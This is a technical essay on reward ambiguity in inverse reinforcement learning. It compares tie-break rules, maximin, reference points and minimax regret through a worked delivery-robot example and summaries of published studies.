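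Their own application had plenty of data on every feature that mattered. They recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks and extracted about 13,000 trips, each described by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. On held-out trips, the model's best guess shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for the fastest route. These trips used the same road network and features as the training trips. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can predict familiar drivers on familiar roads, but little evidence about the weight it gives a feature missing from the data.

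### Few changes and few features

Another family of rules applies Occam's razor directly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* studies agents whose reward may change over time, such as an animal that explores, gets thirsty and then heads home. Even more reward functions fit the observed choices when the reward can differ at every step, and the paper proposes two ways to pick among them.

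One rule is to choose the reward that changes least often over time. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending a stretch of time for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour. When that fails, it starts a new stretch. This procedure provably finds the smallest number of changes. The other rule is to choose rewards that combine as few feature functions as possible. The reward at each time step becomes one column of a matrix, and the aim is to minimise the matrix's rank, which is the number of linearly independent columns. Exact minimisation is hard, so the algorithm instead minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute.

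With too little data, the first rule finds too few changes. In a test with five true changes over 50 steps, it found an average of 1.1 from 200,000 recorded runs and needed 8 million runs to find all five reliably.

The second rule had a more relevant test. The algorithm learned in an open 5 × 5 grid, then planned in a grid with walls and in another with "sticky" cells that were hard to leave. The score is the log-likelihood of what an agent with the true reward would do in these new grids, so scores closer to zero are better.

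| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy under the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank rule | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, reused unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Maximum entropy with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward transferred well, whereas the maximum entropy reward did worse than copying the old behaviour. But the true reward in this test was a mixture of just two features, "home" and "water", so the test was built to satisfy the low-rank rule's assumption. The maximum entropy method had to fit a constant reward to an agent whose reward kept changing. The old behaviour also left no doubt about the value of any kind of cell in the new grids.

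For the delivery robot, the corresponding rule is to use as few non-zero weights as possible. The owner's choices require a non-zero g, so the rule sets u to zero. It allows any g between −6 and −2, and plan P is again the best choice.

### The centre of the set

Instead of looking for the strongest or simplest explanation, a learner can take the average of all the explanations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, defend this as a compromise between trusting an arbitrary reward and preparing for the worst one. The average reward is called the centroid, and their justification for it is short. Let V*(r) be the best value attainable under reward r and V_π(r) the value of policy π. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the average shortfall over the consistent set is

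average of [V*(r) − V_π(r)] = average of V*(r) − V_π(r̄),

where r̄ is the centroid. The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The policy that is best under the centroid is therefore the one with the smallest average shortfall.

This holds for any weighting of the rewards, so it doesn't tell us which weights to choose. A common choice is to bound every reward between −1 and 1 and weight them all equally. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this favours some behaviours, because they are optimal under a larger share of the rewards than others are. The same happens in the robot example. Suppose that, before the owner made her choices, g could be anything from −10 to 10. She would take the grass in both choices under 60% of these values, avoid it in both under 20%, and choose as she did under the other 20%. Weighting the values of g equally therefore amounts to assuming that she probably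 likes crossing grass, or at least doesn't mind it much.

Lazzati and Metelli correct this by bounding other quantities. Recall that a reward fits an optimal expert if it consists of potential shaping plus a loss for each action she avoided. They bound the value of each state and the size of each loss, with an adjustment that gives every deterministic policy an equal share of the rewards. The shaping terms are symmetric around zero, so they vanish in the average, and each loss averages half its maximum. After rescaling, what remains is

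- 1 for the expert's action in a state she visited,
- 0 for any other action in that state,
- 1/A for every action in a state she never visited, where A is the number of actions.

This formula does not need the transition probabilities, so the learner can apply it to recorded behaviour alone. It also needs little data. If the expert visits 50 states and each run has at least a 10% chance of reaching each of them, about 70 sufficiently long runs are enough for a 95% chance of recovering the formula exactly.

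In the original environment, any policy that is optimal under this centroid is also optimal under the expert's true reward. In a new environment, the agent mostly tries to repeat the expert's actions. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the arrow controls on a grid worked in reverse, and the agent still tried to press the same arrows in the same cells. That would be right if the expert cared about which arrows she pressed, but wrong if she was trying to reach a particular place. They also show that the equal weighting of behaviours may not carry over to a new environment. And if a constraint forbids the expert's action in a familiar state, the formula gives a reward of 0 for any other action there but 1/A for each step in an unvisited state, which makes unvisited states more attractive.

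The plain average of the robot's consistent set is g = −4 and u = 0. Plan P then scores 12, while Q and R tie at 6. The value of u comes entirely from the assumed range of −10 to 10. If the range were −30 to 10, u would average −10 and P would score 2.

### Three meanings of weight maximisation

Another option is to pick the reward function with the largest weights among those that fit the observed choices. "Weight maximisation" has no standard definition and could refer to at least three different rules.

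- **Largest signed sum:** maximise the sum of the weights, so that a weight of 10 counts for more than one of −10. This assumes that everything unknown is as good as the data allow.
- **Largest norm:** maximise the length of the weight vector, √(g² + u²) in the robot example, so that 10 and −10 count equally. The appeal is that strong preferences often make the observed choices look decisive.
- **Largest penalties:** make the sum of the weights as low as possible, which makes unknown features as costly as the data allow. Of the three, only this one is meant to be cautious.

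All of them need a fixed scale and outer bounds, because otherwise scaling up a reward would always give larger weights that fit equally well. In the robot example, the known goal and step values fix the scale, and the assumed range for u sets the bounds.

| Rule | g | u | Plan picked | Score it expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest signed sum | −2 | 10 | P | 22 |
| Summed margin, small size penalty | −6 | 0 | P | 12 |
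| Maximum entropy, starting at u = 0 | about −3.6 | 0 | P | 12 |
| Fewest non-zero weights | −6 to −2 | 0 | P | 12 |
| Centroid | −4 | 0 | P | 12 |
| Largest norm | −6 | 10 or −10 | P or R | 22 or 6 |
| Largest penalties | −6 | −10 | R | 6 |

Most of the rules pick plan P, but their agreement is not evidence that P is safe. Four of them set u to 0 for reasons unrelated to the terrain: a size penalty, the starting point of training, a preference for fewer features, and the middle of an assumed range. P could still be worth as little as 2.

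A weight of zero is not always a neutral guess either. Suppose the designer describes the same terrain with different features, giving every rough cell, grass or unseen, the weight g and unseen cells an additional weight d. The two descriptions can express exactly the same rewards, with u = g + d, but the summed-margin rule with a small penalty now sets g to −6 and d to 0, so u becomes −6. Plan P drops from 12 to 6 and ties with R. This happens because the penalty favours weights of zero, and what a zero weight means depends on the designer's choice of features. The centroid avoids this problem because describing the same set in different coordinates does not move its centre.

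The largest-norm rule does not determine u, the only weight that matters here, because u = 10 and u = −10 give the same norm. P is excellent under u = 10 but worse than Q and R under u = −10. A tiny change in the assumed range would break the tie. With a range of −10 to 9.9, the rule would give u = −10 and the robot would take R, while a range of −9.9 to 10 would give u = 10 and the robot would take P.

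*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (2018) models a cautious agent as playing against an adversary who picks the consistent reward. The adversary only needs to consider the corners of the consistent set, and which corner is worst depends on the agent's policy. Picking the reward with the largest norm also selects a corner, so it can be mistaken for caution, but it ignores the policy.

### When the largest penalties are safe

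The largest-penalty rule does guarantee a good worst case if one consistent reward is the worst for every available policy at once. Let W be the consistent set and φ(π) the average feature counts of policy π. Suppose W contains a reward w₀ such that

w₀·φ(π) ≤ w·φ(π) for every available policy π and every w in W.

The lowest value of each policy over the set is then its value under w₀:

min over w in W of w·φ(π) = w₀·φ(π).

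The policy with the highest value under w₀ therefore has the highest worst-case value. If the true reward is in W, the policy's actual value is at least as high as the planner calculated.

The rule is guaranteed to find such a reward if the count of every feature with an unknown weight is zero or positive, and W contains the reward that sets each unknown weight to its minimum. Lowering one of these weights can then never raise a policy's value, so this reward gives every policy its lowest value. It also has the smallest sum of weights, because any other reward in W has at least one higher weight and none lower.

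Both conditions hold in the robot example. A route cannot cross a negative number of cells, and the owner's choices limit g without linking it to u, so −6 and −10 can occur together. Under these weights, P is worth 2, Q is worth 4 and R is worth 6, the lowest value each can have. R therefore also has the best worst case.

The guarantee can fail when feature counts are negative. Suppose a feature is the number of metres climbed, with descents counted as negative, and its weight is somewhere between −3 and −1. Choosing the largest penalty, −3, gives a two-metre descent a score of 6. If the true weight is −1, the descent should score only 2, so the "cautious" reward overstates its value.

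The guarantee can also reduce the reward the robot earns. If the unseen terrain turns out to be worth 10, the robot gives up 16 points by taking R. If every route to the goal took 8 steps and crossed two unseen cells, the rule would value each route at 20 − 8 − 20 = −8 and the robot would stay put, however unlikely it was that the terrain was that bad.

### Two hazards that always appeared together

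The condition that every unknown weight can be at its minimum at the same time fails as soon as the data link two weights. Suppose every route on the old maps crossed either both of two hazards or neither. The owner was indifferent between crossing the pair and walking ten extra steps. Write h₁ and h₂ for the weights of the two hazards. Her indifference gives

h₁ + h₂ = −10,

and if neither hazard can be a benefit, each weight is between −10 and 0. The data do not show how the ten points divide between them.

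On a new map, the hazards are in separate places. Route U crosses only hazard 1, and route V crosses only hazard 2. Detour W avoids both but loses 6 points for its extra steps. Ignoring the reward that all three routes share, U is worth h₁, V is worth h₂ and W is worth −6.

| h₁ | h₂ | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −6 |
| −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −6 |
| 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 | −6 |

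The weight vector has a length of 10 in the first and last rows and about 7.1 in the middle row, so the largest-norm rule selects (−10, 0) or (0, −10). Suppose it selects (−10, 0). The robot then avoids hazard 1 and takes route V, because this reward puts the whole penalty on hazard 1 and none on hazard 2. If the true reward is (0, −10), the crossing incurs a penalty of 10, while the detour would have incurred 6. Selecting (0, −10) leads to the same mistake on route U if the true reward is (−10, 0).

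Preferring the simplest explanation, meaning the one with the fewest non-zero feature weights, again gives (−10, 0) and (0, −10), the same two solutions as preferring the largest weights. Preferring the largest signed sum or the largest total penalty rules out none of the solutions that fit the data, because the two weights always add up to −10. The size penalty in Ng and Russell's programme doesn't rule any out either, since the absolute values always add up to 10.

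The two hazards have identical counts on every old route, so under maximum entropy their weights receive identical gradients and the difference between them never changes. If both weights start at zero, they stay equal, and a joint weight of −10 gives −5 each, which is also the centroid. U and V then tie at −5 and beat the detour. The robot crosses one of the hazards expecting to lose 5 points, but the true loss could be anything from 0 to 10.

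The safety condition fails because U is worst under (−10, 0) and V is worst under (0, −10). A reward of (−10, −10) would be worst for both and would make the robot take W, but it contradicts the owner's choices, which imply a total loss of 10 points for the pair, not 20. That reward is also more pessimistic than necessary. A coin toss between U and V loses only 5 points on average under every consistent reward, so it has the best worst case of any policy.

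For a short list of plans, a designer can check in advance whether one consistent reward is the worst for every plan. She adds up the lowest value of each plan, then finds the lowest total the plans can have under a single consistent reward. The two results are equal exactly when such a worst reward exists. On the robot's first new map, both are 2 + 4 + 6 + 0 = 12. With the coupled hazards, the separate minimums add up to −26, but the three routes total −16 under every consistent reward, so no single reward is the worst for all three.

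## Choosing the policy with the best worst case

Every tie-break rule settles on one reward and then plans for it. A cautious agent can instead compare policies directly, by how badly each could turn out. With W again standing for the consistent set and φ(π) for a policy's average feature counts, the agent looks for the policy that solves

max over π of [ min over w in W of w·φ(π) ].

The inner minimum is a policy's lowest value across all consistent rewards. The maximin policy is the one whose lowest value is highest.

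On the robot's new map, the lowest values are 2 for plan P, 4 for plan Q, 6 for plan R and 0 for staying put, so the robot takes R. P would earn more than R whenever u is above −6, which is 80% of the assumed range, but maximin ignores that share because only the lower limit of u affects the choice. If the owner could rule out values below −5, P's lowest value would rise to 7 and the robot would take P, although u could still be anything from −5 to 10.

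### Unknown utilities and unknown features

Economists face a similar problem. A utility function scores outcomes for a person much as a reward function does for an agent, and an adviser rarely knows a client's utility function exactly. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, consider every utility function that agrees with what the adviser does know, such as the client's preferences between particular lotteries or the fact that she is risk averse. They then choose the option whose worst-case expected utility across these functions is highest. Their 2011 working draft illustrates the method with a portfolio problem.

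Suppose a client prefers a sure £30 to an even chance of £100 or nothing. On a scale where nothing has utility 0 and £100 has utility 1, the gamble is worth 0.5, so £30 must be worth at least 0.5. If she is risk averse, each extra pound adds no more utility than the one before, so £20 is worth at least two thirds as much as £30, and therefore at least 1/3. Now she must choose between a sure £20 and the same gamble. The worst case for £20 is 1/3 and the gamble is always worth 0.5, so applying maximin to be cautious about what she wants means choosing the gamble, which is the riskier option.

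Armbruster and Delage also offer a version based on certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount the client would find equally good. For this gamble it is at most £30, and it can be close to zero if her first few pounds matter enormously to her. The certainty equivalent of a sure £20 is £20, so this version picks the £20. The two rules use the same information and the same caution but disagree because they measure the worst case in different units. In a third version, the adviser can require an option to be at least as good as some benchmark under every admissible utility function.

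*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats the choice of a policy as a game against an opponent who chooses the reward. Its main method compares the learner with an expert, but the paper also covers the case with no expert, where the learner knows which features are good but nothing about how much each one matters. The feature weights can then be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the learner chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over all such weights.

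Their algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then reduces each feature's weight according to how well that policy scored on it. After rescaling, the features on which the policy scored poorly have more weight, so they count for more in choosing the next policy. At the end, the learner picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random and follows it from start to finish. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 100 doubles it.

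Syed and Schapire tried this on a simulated three-lane motorway. The features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Without an expert, the algorithm produced a car that drove at medium speed, hit nothing and never left the road. They call this the best policy for the worst case, but on their scoring it is only one of several. Avoiding collisions scored at most 0.5 per step, and even the slowest speed scored 0.5, so a slow car that hit nothing would have had the same worst case. The algorithm probably produced the faster car because it never reduces a weight to zero, so speed always kept some weight. Maximin alone can't choose between two policies with the same lowest value, even if one is better in every other case.

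### Finding the policy without listing every option

The robot has only four plans, but a 50 × 50 grid with four moves per cell has 4^2500 deterministic policies, a number with about 1,500 digits. The consistent set may also have a vast number of corners. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, by Huang, Wu, Precup and Cai, shows how to find the maximin policy using only an ordinary planner, a program that finds the best policy for one given reward.

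The designer can define the consistent set in several ways. She can write down linear inequalities, for instance because she knows that some policy earns more than a certain amount. She can also supply a nearly optimal expert, with a limit ε on how far the expert falls short of the best possible total reward. If that best total is positive, she can set the limit as a proportion of it instead of a fixed amount. She can also combine several experts who worked in different environments, each with their own ε, as long as the same features and weights apply everywhere. The agent can then act in yet another environment, which may contain features that no expert encountered.

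If all the weights are unknown, no policy can have a lowest value above 0, because the zero reward fits any expert's choices. An agent that can score 0 by staying put then has no reason to do anything else. Part of the reward therefore has to be known in advance, like the 20 points for reaching the goal in the robot example.

Huang and colleagues rewrite the maximin problem as a linear programme. Let Φ be the set of feature counts that policies can produce. The task is to

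maximise z subject to z ≤ w·φ for every w in W, with φ in Φ.

The policy is guaranteed to earn at least z under every consistent reward. There are infinitely many constraints, so no program can write them all down, but the ellipsoid method needs only a procedure that either accepts a point or returns a constraint the point violates. The method starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain the solution and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method discards the part of the ellipsoid on the wrong side, encloses what remains in a smaller ellipsoid, and tests the new centre.

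To check a candidate reward, the planner computes the best policy under it. If that policy beats the expert by more than ε, the candidate is inconsistent, and the comparison with that policy is the violated constraint. To check a candidate guarantee, the procedure searches the consistent set for the reward under which the proposed policy is worth least. For example, if the proposal were plan P with a guarantee of 5, the search would return a reward with u = −10, under which P is worth 2. The constraint from that reward then rules out this proposal and many others.

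The procedure must also check that some policy can produce the proposed feature counts. Huang and colleagues use a classical result: a method that can find the farthest point of a convex set in any direction can also be used to test whether a given point lies in the set. The planner finds these farthest points for the set of achievable feature counts. To turn the solution into a policy, the method writes its average feature counts as a weighted average of the feature counts of policies the planner has already found. The agent then draws one of these policies at random, with the weights as probabilities, so the exact solution may be random even if the environment is not.

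This method takes polynomial time if the planner does, but it runs the ellipsoid method inside itself and is slow in practice. Huang and colleagues therefore add a faster, approximate method called follow the perturbed leader. In each round,

- the agent adds up all the weights that its opponent has chosen so far, adds some random noise, and computes the best policy for the result;
- the opponent adds up the feature counts of all the agent's policies so far, adds noise, and picks the consistent weights that give this total the lowest value.

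After T rounds, the agent picks one of its policies at random, each with equal probability. Syed and Schapire's method would be impractical here because it would need a separate weight for every corner of the consistent set, whereas their set had only one corner per feature.

With k features, and with probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the resulting policy's guarantee falls short of the best possible one by at most

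k² (6 + 4√ln(1/ξ)) / √T.

This bound is loose. With 5 features, each weight between −1 and 1, 5,000 rounds and 90% confidence, it allows a shortfall of about 4.6. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 would take about 10 million rounds. In practice, Huang and colleagues found that the method seemed to converge after 325 rounds on a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features, which took 55 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. They also prove a version of the guarantee for planners that are only approximately right. This version allows a further shortfall, which the designer can make as small as she likes with more computation.

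### Tests on unfamiliar terrain

Their main experiment resembles the delivery robot's problem. An expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain in equal shares. The agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid with the same four types and a fifth that the expert had never encountered. Reaching the goal was worth 10, and each familiar terrain had a weight between −0.5 and 0. The expert could fall short of the optimum by up to ε = 0.5. For comparison, Huang and colleagues used a planner that knew the four familiar weights exactly and gave the fifth a random weight between −1 and 0.

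Over 100 runs, the maximin policy avoided the new terrain completely, while the comparison policy often crossed it. The maximin policy also used the familiar terrains in proportions close to the expert's. In another version, the agent moved in a random direction 10% of the time, so it could enter the new terrain by accident. The maximin policy then stayed farther from the new terrain and crossed it only rarely.

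The results confirm that the method works as intended, but a much simpler rule might have worked as well. The new terrain's weight was unconstrained, so giving it the largest permitted penalty would also have made the agent avoid it. A planner that guesses at random is a weak baseline. Huang and colleagues also selected maps on which the agent could still reach the goal under every consistent reward, which excludes the maps most likely to reveal excessive caution. And they compared the terrain that each policy crossed, which doesn't show how much reward the agent lost by taking detours.

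A second experiment used CartPole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step. Huang and colleagues added a blue zone to the left of the centre and a yellow zone to the right. Each step in the blue zone earned −2 and each step in the yellow zone earned 2, but the agent was not given either number. Expert A had worked with only the blue zone and avoided it. Given only her behaviour, the agent stayed in a narrow band slightly to the right of the centre and avoided both zones. When Huang and colleagues added the behaviour of Expert B, who had worked with only the yellow zone and moved into it, the agent went further right.

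The agent's caution had lost it a lot of reward, because the yellow zone was worth twice as much per step as keeping the pole up. An extra demonstration made the agent less cautious without any change to the rule. The demonstration had to involve the yellow zone, because no amount of extra data from Expert A could have had the same effect.

### Why planning for the worst reward can fail

The agent's game has an attractive property. If the agent may randomise, the set of feature counts it can produce is convex, because a mixture of two policies has the average of their feature counts. The consistent set is convex too when its constraints are linear. If both sets are also closed and bounded, von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, as Syed and Schapire use it:

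max over π of min over w of w·φ(π) = min over w of max over π of w·φ(π).

On the left, the agent commits to a policy and the opponent replies with the worst reward for it, while on the right, the opponent commits to a reward and the agent replies with the best policy. The value is the same whoever commits first. The reward that solves the right-hand side is the least favourable reward, meaning the consistent reward under which the best policy achieves the lowest value.

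Together, the maximin policy π* and the least favourable reward w° form a saddle point:

w°·φ(π) ≤ w°·φ(π*) ≤ w·φ(π*) for every π and every w in W.

The left inequality means no policy does better than π* under w°, and the right one means no consistent reward gives π* a lower value than w° does. On the robot's new map, w° is g = −6 and u = −10. Plan R is the unique best plan under this reward, and no consistent reward makes R worth less than 6, so both inequalities hold. Randomising over plans cannot raise the worst case above 6, because no mixture is worth more than that under w°.

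An ordinary planner given w° can return a policy that doesn't have the best worst case, because it only checks the left inequality. In the example of the two hazards that always appeared together, the weights add up to −10. Route U crosses one hazard, route V crosses the other, and detour W loses 6. The best route loses at most 5, since at least one hazard must have a weight of −5 or higher. It loses the full 5 only when both weights are −5, so the least favourable reward w° is the same as the centroid. U and V tie for best under w°, so a planner may return either of them, although each can lose 10 and the detour only 6.

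Only one mixture of U and V also satisfies the right inequality. If the robot takes U with probability p, the opponent can put the whole penalty on the hazard that the robot crosses more often, for an expected loss of 10p or 10(1 − p), whichever is larger. This loss is smallest at p = 1/2, where it is 5. Without randomising, the best the robot can guarantee is a loss of 6, so the theorem fails by 1 point if the robot must pick a single route.

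Changing the objective so that every reward has a unique best policy solves the problem. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves this for an objective that includes an entropy term, which rewards a policy for spreading its choices. The policy that is best under the least favourable reward is then also the maximin policy for that objective. For the two hazards, a small entropy bonus would break the tie between U and V by making the robot take them equally often. With a bonus of 0.2 times the entropy, it would also take the detour in about 0.3% of cases.

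Schied (2004) studies an investor who does not know the true probabilities of market events. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, the same probability distribution is least favourable for every utility function, so the investor can use it to solve an ordinary investment problem. Designers of cautious agents can't assume that a single least favourable case will be enough. They should compute the worst value of the policy the planner returns and compare it with the policy's value under the reward that the planner used. For route U, the two values are −10 and −5, so it was a mistake to treat the planner's reward as the worst case for that route.

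### Tossing a coin over a hazard

The robot's guarantee of losing no more than 5 is an average over the coin toss. If the true weights are −10 and 0, a single delivery loses either 10 or nothing, while the detour would lose 6 for certain. The coin toss is the better choice for anyone who cares about the average, but an owner who gets only one delivery may reasonably also care about how much that delivery could lose.

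Over many deliveries, the average becomes a better guide to the actual loss. If the robot tosses a fresh coin each time, it loses about 500 points over 100 deliveries, compared with 600 for the detour, and does worse than the detour just under 2% of the time. Alternating between U and V is better still, because the robot then loses exactly 10 points on every two deliveries, however the penalty divides. But under the policies of both Syed and Schapire and Huang and colleagues, the robot would draw once at the start and stick to the result. If a whole fleet followed the same draw, the robots' losses would not average out.

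Randomising also requires the robot to commit to the result of the coin toss. Suppose the coin comes up U, which selects a route that could lose 10, while a detour would lose only 6. If the robot applied maximin again after the toss, it would take the detour and lose the advantage of randomising. The argument for going ahead is that the weights were fixed before the toss, so the coin doesn't affect which hazard carries the penalty. The argument against is that the robot now knows which hazard it will cross but still doesn't know how bad that hazard is.

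In *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, the economists Dean and Ortoleva describe a person who prefers to hedge with such mixtures whether or not she knows the probabilities. When the probabilities are unknown, she considers a set of possible ones, but she also distorts known ones pessimistically. Such a person may reject the coin. If she gives the bad side of an even coin a weight of more than 0.6, its worst case is a loss of more than 6, so she prefers the detour.

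This matters little if later deliveries can make up for a loss, but a great deal if the loss is permanent, as it would be if the hazard could injure someone. An accurate reward function would penalize a permanent loss enough for the average to account for it, but a designer who already distrusts her reward function has little reason to assume it does. She can require the guarantee to hold for every result of the coin toss, not just on average. The toss then counts as a possible loss of 10, so the robot takes the detour, which lowers the guaranteed average value by 1 point.

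### When staying put wins

A harsher criticism of maximin is that it ignores how likely each reward is and may reject every useful option. Suppose a strip of unseen terrain now lies across the whole map, so each of the robot's three routes crosses exactly one unseen cell, and the designer can't rule out a u of −50. The last column of the table gives the values if the strip turns out mild.

| Plan | Value | Lowest value | Value if u = −1 and g = −4 |
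|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 + u | −38 | 11 |
| Q | 10 + g + u | −46 | 5 |
| R | 6 + u | −44 | 5 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot stays put. It would do so even if the strip were almost certainly mild, because maximin treats a 1% chance of the worst case the same as a 99% chance. If u were −1 with a probability of 99% and −50 with a probability of 1%, plan P would be worth about 10.5 on average. P would remain better on average than staying put until the chance of −50 reached about 22%.

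Refusals are more likely in large environments. If each cell on a route has an independent 5% chance of containing something new, a 10-cell route has a 60% chance of being entirely familiar, but a 50-cell route has only an 8% chance. If the bounds on new features are wide enough, a maximin agent may refuse to act in most of the places where a reward function was supposed to be more useful than copied behaviour.

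The decision also depends heavily on where the designer sets the lower limit on u. With a limit of −11, plan P's lowest value is 1 and the robot sets off, but with a limit of −13 it stays put. With no limit, every route has an infinitely bad worst case. Lazzati and Metelli similarly point out that every policy's worst-case shortfall from the best policy is infinite unless something bounds the rewards. They add that it's unclear what bias the usual bounds introduce, and call worst-case methods potentially too conservative.

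The main defence is that the designer has no probabilities to use. Huang and colleagues call their approach "arguably more robust" than a method that infers a distribution over rewards, because theirs doesn't assume one. This defence is strong for the unseen terrain, because the owner's choices contain no information about u. A figure like 99% would have to come from somewhere else, and if the designer made it up, or spread the probability evenly over the range, the robot would be acting on her guess.

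But the designer also supplied the range, and a range is itself a judgement about likelihood. Anyone who sets the lower limit at −10 treats −11 as impossible. With noisy data, the learner keeps every reward that fits well enough to pass some cutoff, so a reward just inside the cutoff may determine the entire plan while one just outside has no influence. The defence works best when the designer has independent grounds for the bound but none for the probabilities. For example, if the worst possible outcome is losing the robot and its parcel, their price gives her a lower limit even if she has no idea how often the terrain destroys robots.

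Maximin does not always favour inaction either. The robot stays put in this example because doing so is worth exactly 0 under every reward. If the parcel contained urgent medicine and the robot could lose 60 points by failing to deliver it, the lowest value of staying put would be −60. The robot would then choose plan P, whose lowest value is −38.

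## Choosing what the worst case is measured against

A plan's lowest value depends on which outcome counts as zero. In the robot example, staying put is worth 0 under every reward, so a plan's lowest value is also the smallest amount by which it beats staying put. The designer could instead measure every plan against another outcome, called the reference point. She would then subtract the reference point's value under each reward from the plan's value under that reward before looking for the worst case.

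If she knew how likely each reward was and maximised expected value, the reference point wouldn't matter. Write V_π(w) for the value of policy π under weights w, and c(w) for the value of the reference point. Then

E[V_π(w) − c(w)] = E[V_π(w)] − E[c(w)],

and the last term is the same for every policy, so the ranking stays the same. With maximin, the agent solves

max over π of min over w in W of [V_π(w) − c(w)].

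Different policies have different worst-case reward functions, and c(w) may be larger for some of these than for others. Subtracting c(w) can therefore change the ranking of policies, unless c(w) is the same for every reward function consistent with the observed choices.

On the robot's new map, plan P is worth 12 + u, plan Q 10 + g, plan R 6 and staying put 0, with g between −6 and −2 and u between −10 and 10. Q's score measured against P is (10 + g) − (12 + u) = −2 + g − u, with a minimum of −18 at g = −6 and u = 10. P's score measured against Q is 2 + u − g, with a minimum of −6 at g = −2 and u = −10. The table gives the lowest score of each plan against each reference point.

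| Plan | Against staying put | Against P | Against Q | Against R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| Q | 4 | −18 | 0 | −2 |
| R | 6 | −16 | −2 | 0 |
| Stay put | 0 | −22 | −8 | −6 |

A designer who measures plans against P, Q or R has in effect already chosen that route, because each of the three wins when it is the reference point. The reference point always scores 0, and another plan can beat it only by being better under every reward that fits the owner's choices. Each of the three routes is best under at least one of those rewards, so no other plan can beat it when it is the reference point.

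She can also change the reference point without noticing. Potential shaping doesn't change how plans rank under a single reward, but the amount it adds may differ between rewards that fit the observed choices. If each reward were shaped with a potential of u at the start and 0 at the end, every plan would lose u points. P would then be worth exactly 12, the lowest values of Q, R and staying put would be −6, −4 and −10, and maximin would choose P instead of R. With a flexible reward model, she could not detect such a shift from the data.

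### A default outcome

One natural reference point is what would happen without the robot. If that outcome has the same value under every reward, as staying put does here, measuring against it gives plain maximin. It can change the robot's choice when the outcome's value is uncertain.

On the earlier map, a strip of unseen terrain lies across every route and u could be as low as −50, so under plain maximin the robot stayed at home. Now suppose an older robot already makes this delivery by plan R and will continue if the new robot does nothing, which makes R the default. R is worth 6 + u and P is worth 12 + u, so P is 6 points better than the default under every reward. Q could be 2 points worse than the default, and cancelling the delivery could be 16 points worse. The new robot therefore takes P. Every route crosses the strip once, so u cancels when the designer compares routes, and it no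 longer matters how low u might be.

This guarantees only that the new robot does better than the old one. If u really is −50, plan P is worth −38 and nobody should be making the delivery. A default is therefore a good reference point only if the designer has reason to think it is acceptable. Tests of inverse reward design also compared several reference points, using a grid world called Lavaland.

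### The expert

Another option is to measure the agent against the person who gave the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several imitation learning algorithms, including Syed and Schapire's, can be read this way. With π_E for the expert's policy, they solve

min over π of max over w in W of [V_πE(w) − V_π(w)].

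The result is the policy whose largest possible shortfall against the expert is smallest. It can be very different from the policy that plain maximin chooses. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* shows this with a grid world that has two routes and two possible rewards. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second. The bottom route earns 90 under both. Huang and colleagues allow the expert to fall short of the best total by up to 25 points, so both rewards fit her behaviour.

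Under plain maximin, the agent compares the routes' lowest scores, 70 for the top and 90 for the bottom, and takes the bottom route. When scores are measured relative to the expert's, the top route scores 0 under both rewards, while the bottom route scores −10 under the first and 20 under the second. The bottom route's lowest score is now −10, which is below 0, so the agent keeps to the top route, as the expert did.

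Huang and colleagues consider the bottom route more robust because it guarantees 90 points. That is true if the total is what matters. But if the first reward is the right one, an agent that takes the bottom route does worse than the expert it learned from. Measuring the worst case against the expert's performance rules this out, though the agent may then repeat a 20-point mistake.

The two rules disagree here only because the designer allows that the expert may make mistakes. If she assumed that the expert was optimal, no route could beat the expert's under any consistent reward, so the expert's route would also have the best worst case under plain maximin. But this holds only on the map where the expert gave her demonstrations. The expert has never planned a route on the new map, so the designer has no expert route to compare against there unless someone asks the expert what she would do.

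### The best policy under each reward

A third reference point is the best that anyone could have done. The regret of a policy under a given reward is the value of the best policy under that reward minus the value of the policy chosen:

regret(π, w) = V*(w) − V_π(w).

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret over the consistent set is smallest. According to *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012), minimax regret was a common criterion for decisions without probabilities, but researchers had only recently proposed it for cases where people's utility functions are not fully known. *Regret-Based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applied it to MDPs with a partly known reward.

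On the robot's new map, minimax regret chooses P.

| Plan | Weights that cause the largest regret | Best plan under them | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | g = −2, u = −10 | Q | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| R | u = 10 | P | 22 − 6 = 16 |
| Q | g = −6, u = 10 | P | 22 − 4 = 18 |
| Stay put | u = 10 | P | 22 − 0 = 22 |

If the robot may randomise, it can lower its largest average regret slightly, to 4.5, by taking P three times in four and Q otherwise. Whether or not it randomises, it never takes R, the choice of plain maximin. In Huang and colleagues' example, however, both rules choose the bottom route, which can lose at most 10 points compared with the best route, while the top route can lose 20.

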